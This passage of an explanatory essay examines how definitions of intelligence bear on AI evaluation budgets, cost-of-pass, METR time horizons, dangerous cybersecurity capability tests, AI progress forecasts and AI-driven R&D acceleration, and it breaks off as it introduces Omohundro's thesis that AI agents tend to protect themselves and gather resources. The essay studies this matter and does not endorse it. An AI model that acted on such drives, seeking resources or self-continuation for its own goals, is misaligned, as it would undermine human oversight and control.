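Chen, who judges definitions by Carnap's standards, argues that learning efficiency fails as a universal definition of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, takes a milder position, doubting that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepting that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

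Ordinary cases support the doubt. An elderly engineer may take months to learn a new computer program and still diagnose a failing engine better than anyone else. In Chollet's terms, the diagnosis shows skill, and her intelligence lies in how efficiently she acquired that skill. Most people would call the diagnosis itself intelligent, particularly if the fault was unusual. Chollet can reply that diagnosing an unusual fault requires her to generalize, so his formula rewards some of what we admire. That reply is weaker if she recognizes the fault at once because she has seen so many engines.

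Chollet, though, wrote that many definitions may be valid in different contexts and that his was not the "one true" definition. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all intelligence on a single scale, because he thinks any measure has to specify a range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range we can currently assess. He meant his definition to guide research and test design. The objection has more force against *ARC-AGI-3*, which says intelligence is "fundamentally defined as" efficiency, and against the leaderboard's statement about true intelligence. Chollet's argument supports using learning efficiency to compare systems on tasks that are new to all of them, but it doesn't show that a system which already knows the answer is less intelligent in every sense.

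## Budgets and costs in capability evaluations

The budget in a capability test can determine the score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark, SecEval, whose settings allow a model only five tokens per answer. The service that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 didn't accept limits below 16 tokens, so every request failed. The scoring program still found the right letter in a few of the error messages and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

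The 0.3% result is not a plausible measure of what GPT-5.4 knows about security. But a limit can also cut a model off halfway through a real solution, and how to treat that failure depends on how we define intelligence. Someone who counts only results will want to raise the limit and rerun the test, while someone who also counts resources may consider the failure fair.

### Reporting rules

Suppose two systems each attempt the same tasks with a budget of $1 per task, then $10, then $100. Each system spends its full budget whether or not it succeeds.

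| Spending per task | D solves | E solves | D's cost per success | E's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 20% | $2 | $5 |
| $10 | 60% | 55% | $17 | $18 |
| $100 | 62% | 90% | $161 | $111 |

A goal-achievement definition requires comparing systems by their best scores at any cost, which puts E first with 90%. In practice, testers stop when extra spending no longer helps much. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists this "practical plateau" in its July catalogue of metrics and notes that it isn't well defined if the score never levels off. For example, E might solve 95% of the tasks with $1,000 per task.

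A score at a fixed budget suits definitions based on performance within a limit, such as Russell and Subramanian's or the weaker one Yudkowsky ended up with. D wins at $1 and $10, and E wins at $100, so the ranking depends on the budget.

A plot of score against spending shows both results. The curves for D and E cross, so the plot gives no overall ranking of the two, but readers can work out the other figures from it and apply their own definition of intelligence.

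Cost per success is the natural figure for a ratio definition. D's lowest cost per solved task is $2 and E's is $5, so D ranks first. But with a budget of $100 per task, E costs less per success, so even a ratio needs a stated budget. Ranking by energy per success can also change the order. If D's hardware uses 2 kilowatt-hours for each dollar spent and E's uses half a kilowatt-hour, then with a budget of $1 per task, D uses 4 kilowatt-hours per success and E uses 2.5.

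METR's catalogue also includes a score adjusted for spending, which suits a definition that subtracts a penalty for resource use. The adjusted score is the share of tasks a system would have to solve at no cost to match the net value it achieves at its best level of spending. If a solved task is worth $10, D's best level is $1 per task, which leaves an average net value of $4 per task. Solving 40% of the tasks at no cost would be worth the same, so D's adjusted score is 40%, and E's is 10%. If a solved task is worth $1,000, D's adjusted score is 59% and E's is 80%.

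We can't tell from any of these figures whether a system is intelligent in Wang's or Chollet's sense. Both definitions depend on how the system's behaviour changes with experience, and a system can spend $100 on a task without learning anything it could use on the next one.

Cost per success has a more careful version. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate it separately for each problem, as

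v = C / R

where C is the cost of one attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. An attempt that costs 20 cents and succeeds one time in ten has a cost-of-pass of $2, provided that the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass there is infinite. A cheap system that solves only one easy task in twenty therefore can't win overall, as it can when an examiner divides a score for the whole test by total spending. Erol and colleagues also define a frontier cost-of-pass, which takes the cheapest option for each problem and includes a human expert among the options.

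They found that common ways of spending more computation on an answer usually raise the cost-of-pass. For example, asking a model five times and taking the most common answer costs five times as much, so it lowers the cost-of-pass only if it makes success more than five times as likely. That is impossible if the model already succeeds at least one time in five. Someone who defines intelligence as achieving goals would still welcome the extra accuracy.

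### Which cost to count

*Cost-of-Pass* measures cost in money, but researchers have more often reported a model's size, its speed, or the number of arithmetic operations it performs. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows that these measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, and warns that developers who report only the favourable ones can misrepresent a model's efficiency, perhaps unknowingly.

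*The Framework Tax* (2023) gives two reasons for such disagreements. The first is weight tying, which means using the same parameters in several places in a network. A network that reuses one layer twelve times stores a twelfth as many parameters as one with twelve separate layers of the same size, but it does just as much arithmetic. The second is that operation counts do not reflect how many operations the hardware can do at once. A network that must finish each operation before starting the next will be slower than one that can do most of its operations in parallel, even if the totals are equal.

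All these resources can be measured in money, and some evaluators now report the cost. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, publishes cost and token counts beside its index of scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs, which surprised the researchers. The most expensive setting isn't always the most accurate, so even a tester who cares only about results has to try several levels of spending.

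Prices also hide physical differences between processors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured accuracy per watt and found that local processors would have to become about 1.5 times as efficient to match those in data centres. A count of tokens would miss this difference, because a token can take more energy on one chip than on another.

The price of using a model may also leave out people's work. In 2018, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed that researchers count such neglected costs, noting that these arise throughout a system's life and fall on different people. For example, a developer pays to train a model, and a customer pays someone to check its answers. They suggested treating a new system as an advance if it expands the cost-performance frontier, so a small model that is worse than the best one but much cheaper can count as progress.

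### How scores rise with token budgets

A language model's budget is usually a number of tokens, which normally includes what the model reads and the reasoning it writes for itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a larger budget helps. The researchers ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

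The harness was deliberately simple. When the record of a run grew too long, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it received feedback after each one on whether it was correct. The table compares the highest budget that published evaluations typically use with the much larger budget in this study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
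|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, the budget hardly affects scores, so a single score describes a model well enough. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the usual budgets substantially understate what models can do, although the gains from larger budgets varied widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks gained little because the usual budgets were already large, but they are sensitive to smaller limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that they rose by about 25% between 1 million and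 10 million tokens.

Part of the gain came from the scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any answer in it was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback and 8.3 when it didn't. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user without an answer key would get less from the extra tokens than the headline figures show.

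McFadyen and colleagues compared older and newer models on six benchmarks, including one of the cybersecurity tests. The newer models could solve more tasks on all six. They also needed clearly fewer tokens per solved task on four of them, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Progress therefore appears on all six benchmarks if intelligence is defined by goal achievement, but on only four if it is measured by tokens per solved task.

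A tight token budget affects long tasks most. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled person takes, across 211 software and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time. When a task that takes a person ten times as long also needs five to ten times as many tokens, a fixed budget allows full attempts at short tasks but cuts off attempts at long ones. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

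### People and agents with equal budgets

Whether agents or people do better on a test can also depend on the time budget, even when the problems stay the same. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that both people and agents attempted with various amounts of time. The agents outperformed the people when time was short but fell behind when there was plenty of it.

METR (2026) explains the pattern with a model in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Agents find these quickly and cheaply, but once these run out, more money adds little, while people keep finding other kinds. In this model, if an agent beats a person for $1,000, running it twice wouldn't double the gain, because the second run would mostly find the same improvements as the first.

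METR measures agents by their expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a person would achieve equal improvements. If an agent's horizon is $3,000, the agent is the better buy below that amount, and a person is the better buy above it.

The first test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two regular contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500. It then had six agents start from a record of about 86 seconds and try to beat it. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in the timing, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. By METR's estimate, a person with $3,000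 would gain about 1.2%, so even the best agent matched only a small amount of human work.

Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these attempts, so counting only the agents' tokens would have left out most of it. However, METR thinks that its harness was wasteful and that a better one would run fewer experiments.

More recent results favour the agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. If an agent leads at every level of spending, the curves never cross and there is no finite expenditure horizon. Only a measure that includes costs can then show how large the agent's advantage is. METR's catalogue offers one, which divides what a person would cost by what the agent costs at the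 same score.

*Expenditure on Agents* (2026), written before these results, observes that for most tasks, agents could either do the work more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. This is compatible with AISI's finding that scores keep rising as budgets grow. AISI's curves show gains for each tenfold increase in tokens, and an agent can use ten times as many tokens and still be much cheaper than an expert.

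### Time horizons count human time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent has a given chance of success. Despite its name, it does not measure the time or other resources the agent uses. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

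An agent's time horizon uses the time a person would need for a task as a measure of the task's difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon may itself take more or less than two hours, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that solves a set of tasks in ten minutes each for $2 has the same horizon as one that solves exactly the same tasks in three days each for $5,000.

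METR also distinguishes a long task from a large quantity of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, since each repair may reveal a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The time horizon therefore fits a goal-achievement definition, provided that the agent's budget is large enough not to matter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and set token limits high enough for success rates to level off, and METR still checks whether a model had enough tokens. But ensuring that the budget is large enough gets harder as agents improve. In its post on the expenditure horizon, METR lists the lack of a fully specified budget as a weakness of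 the time horizon, and says this matters most when an agent is still making progress after spending as much as a person would cost.

For cybersecurity tasks, AISI uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly two hours to 14 for the best models. A reported horizon is therefore incomplete without its token budget.

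The human times used to calculate time horizons are uncertain too. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Equal multiples of human time also don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A ratio built on the time horizon, such as human hours per dollar, would have all these problems.

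### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. The choice of budget matters more in these evaluations, because a developer or a government may conclude from a low score that the model is safe to release.

The main argument for a large budget is that a determined user may use a larger one than the tester did. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed as many as 50 million. With a lower limit, those tasks would have seemed beyond the models' ability. Earlier tests by AISI and the security company Irregular also found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a limit chosen for last year's models will hide more of what this year's models can do.

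AISI adds that prices fall, so an attack that is too expensive now may become affordable while the model is still in use. This concern is strongest for models with published weights, since nobody can recall them when the price drops.

However, one can argue that a capability that costs too much to use is not yet a practical threat. An attacker who can hire a human hacker for less gains little from an expensive AI agent. If every theoretical ability counted as a danger, developers might also withhold useful models because of attacks that nobody would pay for.

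This objection is right about what makes a threat practical, but its strength depends on the figures. Suppose tokens cost $10 per million. The 30 million tokens that the network attack required would then cost $300, while twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for NanoGPT. If the agent succeeded every time, it would cost a tenth as much as the expert. If it succeeded only once in twenty attempts, each success would cost $6,000 on average, and the objection would have some force. Real attackers also run a risk that the tests leave out, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

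McFadyen and colleagues consider results at both high and low budgets important, because high budgets show what well-funded groups could achieve and low budgets show what people with little money could. A safety evaluation should therefore report the hardest task a model solved at any budget and the lowest cost at which it solved each dangerous task. If the model fails even with a very large budget, that is fairly good evidence that it lacks the capability, at least with the harness used. If it succeeds only at great expense, the cost gives an idea of how long expense will limit who can use the capability.

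Even generous budgets may be too small. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's set of 71 cybersecurity tasks. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their final scores were only lower bounds. AISI is trying to work out a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

None of this depends on how we define intelligence, because these tests are meant to find out what someone could do with the model.

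### What an evaluation has to report

To apply a goal-achievement definition, a reader needs to know whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. To check this, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 10 million tokens and 57% with 5 million, it is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, and 60% is a lower bound. They treat a gain of less than one point as a sign that the curve has nearly levelled off.

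To apply a ratio definition, readers need the result on each task and the amount spent on every run, including failed runs. Averages aren't enough, because a system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest can have the same average score and cost as one that solves every task half the time. The first system has an infinite cost-of-pass on the tasks it never solves. Evaluators should also report the resources used, such as tokens, running time, hardware and energy, because prices change. They should list the costs of training and human help separately, so that readers can spread them over however many uses they expect.

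Any definition that compares systems within a limit requires results at the same budget, and evaluators should report whether the systems knew the budget. METR points out that someone who expects to work for a week will plan differently from someone who expects to work for a day. A score taken one day into a week-long run may therefore understate what the same agent would have done if it had known it had only a day. This is a drawback of drawing the whole curve of score against budget from a single long run, though that method uses the fewest resources.

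The report also has to describe how the test ran. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting the token limit and stopping rule, the prompt, how answers were extracted and scored, the exact model version, the task selection and the statistical uncertainty. Reports on agent tests should also include the harness, the number of attempts, and whether the system or the examiner chose the final answer. These details can affect scores more than the choice of model does. On another security benchmark, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports that the official settings stopped a model at its first line break, before it had finished reasoning. Letting it finish, then removing the reasoning before scoring, raised the score by 85.9 points.

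## Forecasts of AI progress and of total resource use

A machine may be able to do a job years before it can do it at a price anyone would pay. Forecasters therefore have to say which date they mean. The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask about the later one.

### Milestones with and without a cost condition

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked 352 researchers when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It included cost in the definition because society would change profoundly if machines could do all tasks more cost-effectively than people. Later surveys in the series kept the wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from late 2019, asked instead about machines that can do every or almost every task humans can do now, regardless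 of cost.

| Forecast | What machines must do | Cost condition | 50% date or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2019 | Every or almost every current human task | None | 2060 |
| Researchers, 2023 | Every task, better than workers | Cheaper than workers | 2047 |
| Researchers, 2023 | Any occupation, better than workers | Cheaper than workers | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical professional tasks, better than a 90th-percentile professional | At most five times the cost of human labour | 2050 |

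In the first two rows, the milestone with a cost condition has the earlier date because the researchers answered in different years. The condition itself can only make the milestone harder to reach. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the source of the 2047 figure, reports that the same question had produced a date of 2060 a year earlier. The forecast moved by thirteen years in one year, so we can't measure the effect of the cost condition by comparing surveys from different years.

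Other parts of the wording also have large effects. The two 2023 questions have the same cost condition, but the forecast dates are 69 years apart. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defined the later milestone, full automation of labour, as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply. That definition requires only that such machines be feasible, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that the milestone also requires economic deployment. Perhaps the researchers surveyed found it harder to imagine automating a whole occupation than a list of tasks.

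The 2023 survey was still the latest large one in early 2026. The expert panel in the last row answered in April and May 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results. The panel predicted when more than half of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, so its date includes the time needed to persuade them.

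*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts capability alone. Experienced workers judged how well language models did on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. If the trend continues, the best models will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030. This is compatible with the panel's forecast of 2050, because the paper counts minimally sufficient work as success and sets no limit on cost.

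Progress has mostly been faster than forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right.

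Some forecasts of AGI leave out its definition as well as the resources it would require. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review, ended its October predictions with "AGI 2027" and did not define AGI. Its publishers grade their own predictions each year, but without a definition they could reasonably mark this one right or wrong on the same evidence.

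### From the first result to a cheap one

We can calculate how much a cost condition should move a date. Suppose a machine first does a task at K times the human cost, and the price then falls by a factor of f each year. The price reaches c times the human cost after

log(K / c) / log(f) years

*Scaling inference* gives an example from late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model solved ARC-AGI puzzles at about $3,000 each. If a person would charge $3 per puzzle, K is 1,000.

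| Yearly fall in price | Years to five times the human cost | Years to the human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Fivefold | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Tenfold | 2.3 | 3.0 |

If a forecaster expects the first success in 2035, at this starting cost and with prices falling fivefold a year, their forecast should be 2035 for capability alone, 2038 under the panel's cost condition, and 2039 under the researcher surveys' condition. A cost condition can therefore matter a great deal to someone planning for the next five years, but at these rates it can't explain gaps of several decades between forecasts.

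The delay may also be zero. *Expenditure on Agents* observed that on most tasks, agents were either cheaper than people or could not do the work at all. But the survey questions cover every task, so the date depends on the last task to become cheaper for agents than for people, and the cost of that task may fall more slowly than average.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models the performance gap between the best AI system available and the best one that a user with a fixed budget can run. As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, the budget eventually covers even the largest system, and the gap closes.

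### Falling prices and rising bills

How long the delay lasts depends on how fast prices fall. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running benchmarks on current and older models. They found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about tenfold a year, with the price of a fixed benchmark score falling from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024.

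Prices have fallen not only because algorithms improved, but also because chips improved and competition forced sellers to accept lower profits. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. Measuring efficiency in computation instead of dollars would count only this gain, rather than the whole fall in price.

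Algorithmic gains can be large even on unchanged hardware. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. This reduces the computation per token about 18-fold without a proportionate loss of quality.

The rate of algorithmic progress is still very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. Because this estimate rests on a small set of open models over a short period, the paper combines it with three estimates based on training. The combined estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

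Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Both trends can hold at once, since it gets cheaper to match last year's best result even as this year's best costs more than last year's did.

### How much comes from longer reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the second trend explains much of the recent progress. He examined reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach language models to reason step by step. This training can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can also teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, which requires more computation for every answer.

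Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumes it was trained from. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote to estimate how well it would have done with as few tokens as the older one. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the newer model scored 34 percentage points higher, but only 6 points higher when limited to the same number of tokens. The other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% on another mathematics test.

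Ord (2025) concludes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that progress will depend more on computation per answer than many people expected, and that this lengthens timelines. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute only about half of a newer model's gain over an older one to longer reasoning. Ord replies that they compared the older model with a version of the newer one that had its hidden reasoning switched off but still wrote answers about twice as long.

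Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that the cost per task can rise either because models do larger tasks or because they use more compute relative to the size of the task. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and an old model does one-hour tasks for $5 each, or 5% of the human cost. If a new model does ten-hour tasks for $50 each, the cost per task is ten times higher but still 5% of the human cost. If it does only two-hour tasks, for $100 each, it costs 50% as much as a person. Developers can't repeat the second kind of progress for long before people become cheaper. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though its charts used invented numbers. AISI later found that token use rises roughly in proportion to human time, which is some evidence for Redwood's suspicion.

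Ord's figures and Redwood's argument partly concern different things. Ord held the test fixed, so the longer answers he measured weren't due to larger tasks, and his point holds for those tests. But he studied only one pair of models, now old, and his method can't show whether the next generation needed less reasoning for the same result. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where maximum reasoning effort made the whole test cheaper, show that more reasoning doesn't always cost more. Ord's expectation of longer timelines also fits poorly with Todd's finding that progress was faster than most forecasts predicted.

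### Hardware, algorithms and self-improvement

Whether a gain comes from hardware or from algorithms matters most in forecasts of self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. More processors of the same kind raise a system's capability but usually lower its results per operation, while a better algorithm raises both. (A better chip is an intermediate case, since it can raise results per joule or per dollar without changing results per operation.)

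Suppose a company buys ten times as many processors and its system then achieves three times as much. The system has become more intelligent under a goal-achievement definition, but its intelligence has fallen by 70% under a ratio definition. If the company instead finds an algorithm that achieves three times as much on the old processors, the system has become more intelligent under both definitions. A forecast that AI will rapidly make itself "more intelligent" could therefore come true under one definition but not the other.

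Tadepalli's model shows that self-improvement needs progress in both capability and efficiency. He asks when AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and processors. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, he counts that as a gain in efficiency.

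How much AI speeds up research depends on both its capability and its efficiency. If AI can do 90% of the work instantly but people have to do the rest, and no task can replace another, research can go at most ten times as fast. If AI can do every task but the processors can run only a fixed number of AI researchers, progress slows as new ideas get harder to find. More efficient algorithms increase the number of researchers that the same processors can run.

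For AI progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to more than double what the next round of research can use. Tadepalli estimates that a doubling makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough, and raises the limit set by human-only tasks about elevenfold, which is far more than enough. He derives the second figure partly from the growth of METR's time horizon. When he varied the inputs within plausible ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80%.

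Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability. The model leaves out possible shortages of computation for training and experiments. Its more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Forecasters who track only the best scores, as a goal-achievement definition suggests, would miss this rate, which is the most important input in the model.

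### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on self-improvement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

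The main public measure is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the index includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

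METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up research to have this effect. She treats overall capability as training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth and training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Because researchers also need computation for experiments and tend to find the easiest ideas first, she estimates that AI must be speeding up their work about tenfold.

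Hardware may have contributed by another route. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more processors for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If the computation used for research stays fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computation and labour grow together, doubling both is enough. When Tadepalli counts the extra computation, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

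This dispute also limits the rule that hardware raises capability but not efficiency. The rule holds for a running system, but processors used for experiments can help researchers find algorithms that make the finished system more efficient. If a ratio includes only the resources used to run the system, the whole gain would count as intelligence, whereas including development resources would count the experiments against it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computation, which would help outsiders separate the contribution of experiments from that of intelligence.

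A doubled rate of improvement on METR's capability index doesn't show whether the price of a given result is also falling twice as fast. It is therefore a clearer reason to forecast an earlier date for a capability milestone than for a milestone with a cost condition.

### Whether efficiency reduces total resource use

More efficient AI uses fewer resources for each answer, but people may ask for so many more answers that the total rises. Economists call this a rebound. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the price falls by a factor of p, buyers want p^ε times as many answers. If each answer also needs only 1/g of the resources it used to, total resource use changes by a factor of

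p^ε / g

Suppose efficiency improves tenfold, so that each answer uses a tenth of the resources, and the price also falls tenfold. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, people buy about 32 times as many answers, and total resource use roughly triples. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy about three times as many, and total use falls by about two-thirds. If it is 1, total use stays the same.

| Change | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
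|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as efficient, a tenth of the price | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Three times as efficient, a tenth of the price | 1.05 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Ten times as efficient, a third of the price | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.52 |

The middle row is close to recent experience if the resource is computation and we take the high end of the price estimates. Algorithms reduced computation per answer about threefold a year, while cheaper hardware and competition helped push the price down as much as tenfold. At those rates, total computation rises slightly even when demand responds weakly to price.

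Spending suggests that demand responds strongly to lower prices. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. If prices fell five- to tenfold in 2025 while revenue rose 4.7-fold, buyers got roughly 24 to 47 times as much. If lower prices were the only cause of that increase, the price elasticity of demand would be between 1.7 and 2.0.

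But demand would probably have grown even at constant prices, because models could do work that they couldn't do a year earlier. The true elasticity is therefore probably lower, though revenue figures can't show by how much. They do show that spending on AI has not fallen despite efficiency gains.

*Photons = Tokens* estimates that current models use 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token and notes that efficiency gains don't imply lower total consumption. If the energy per token falls tenfold but the model reasons for 30 times as many tokens, as in Ord's example, even a single answer takes three times as much energy as before.

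According to the website Aigazine, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast that AI's share of US electricity would rise from 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. It also expected the share of work hours that involve AI to rise from 4.1% to 18% by 2030. The electricity share would therefore grow by a factor of 7 by 2030, compared with about 4.4 for the share of work hours. Much of the electricity goes to uses other than assisted work, but the panel evidently did not expect efficiency to offset the growth in demand.

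All of this demand comes from people and firms, who buy answers until another one isn't worth its price. Cheaper lamps can increase a city's electricity use in the same way, because people choose to use more light. An AI agent might have reasons of its own to acquire resources, but a larger electricity bill is not evidence that it does. An agent that nobody pays to run much could still try to get more processors for its own goals, while a billion people could use a great deal of power asking questions of a system that has no such aim.

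## What the instrumental convergence thesis assumes about intelligence

The argument that AI agents would seek resources for purposes of their own comes mainly from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who presented "The Basic AI Drives" at a conference in 2008. He argued that even a system with a harmless goal will tend to protect itself, gather resources and improve itself. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

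### Omohundro's chess robot

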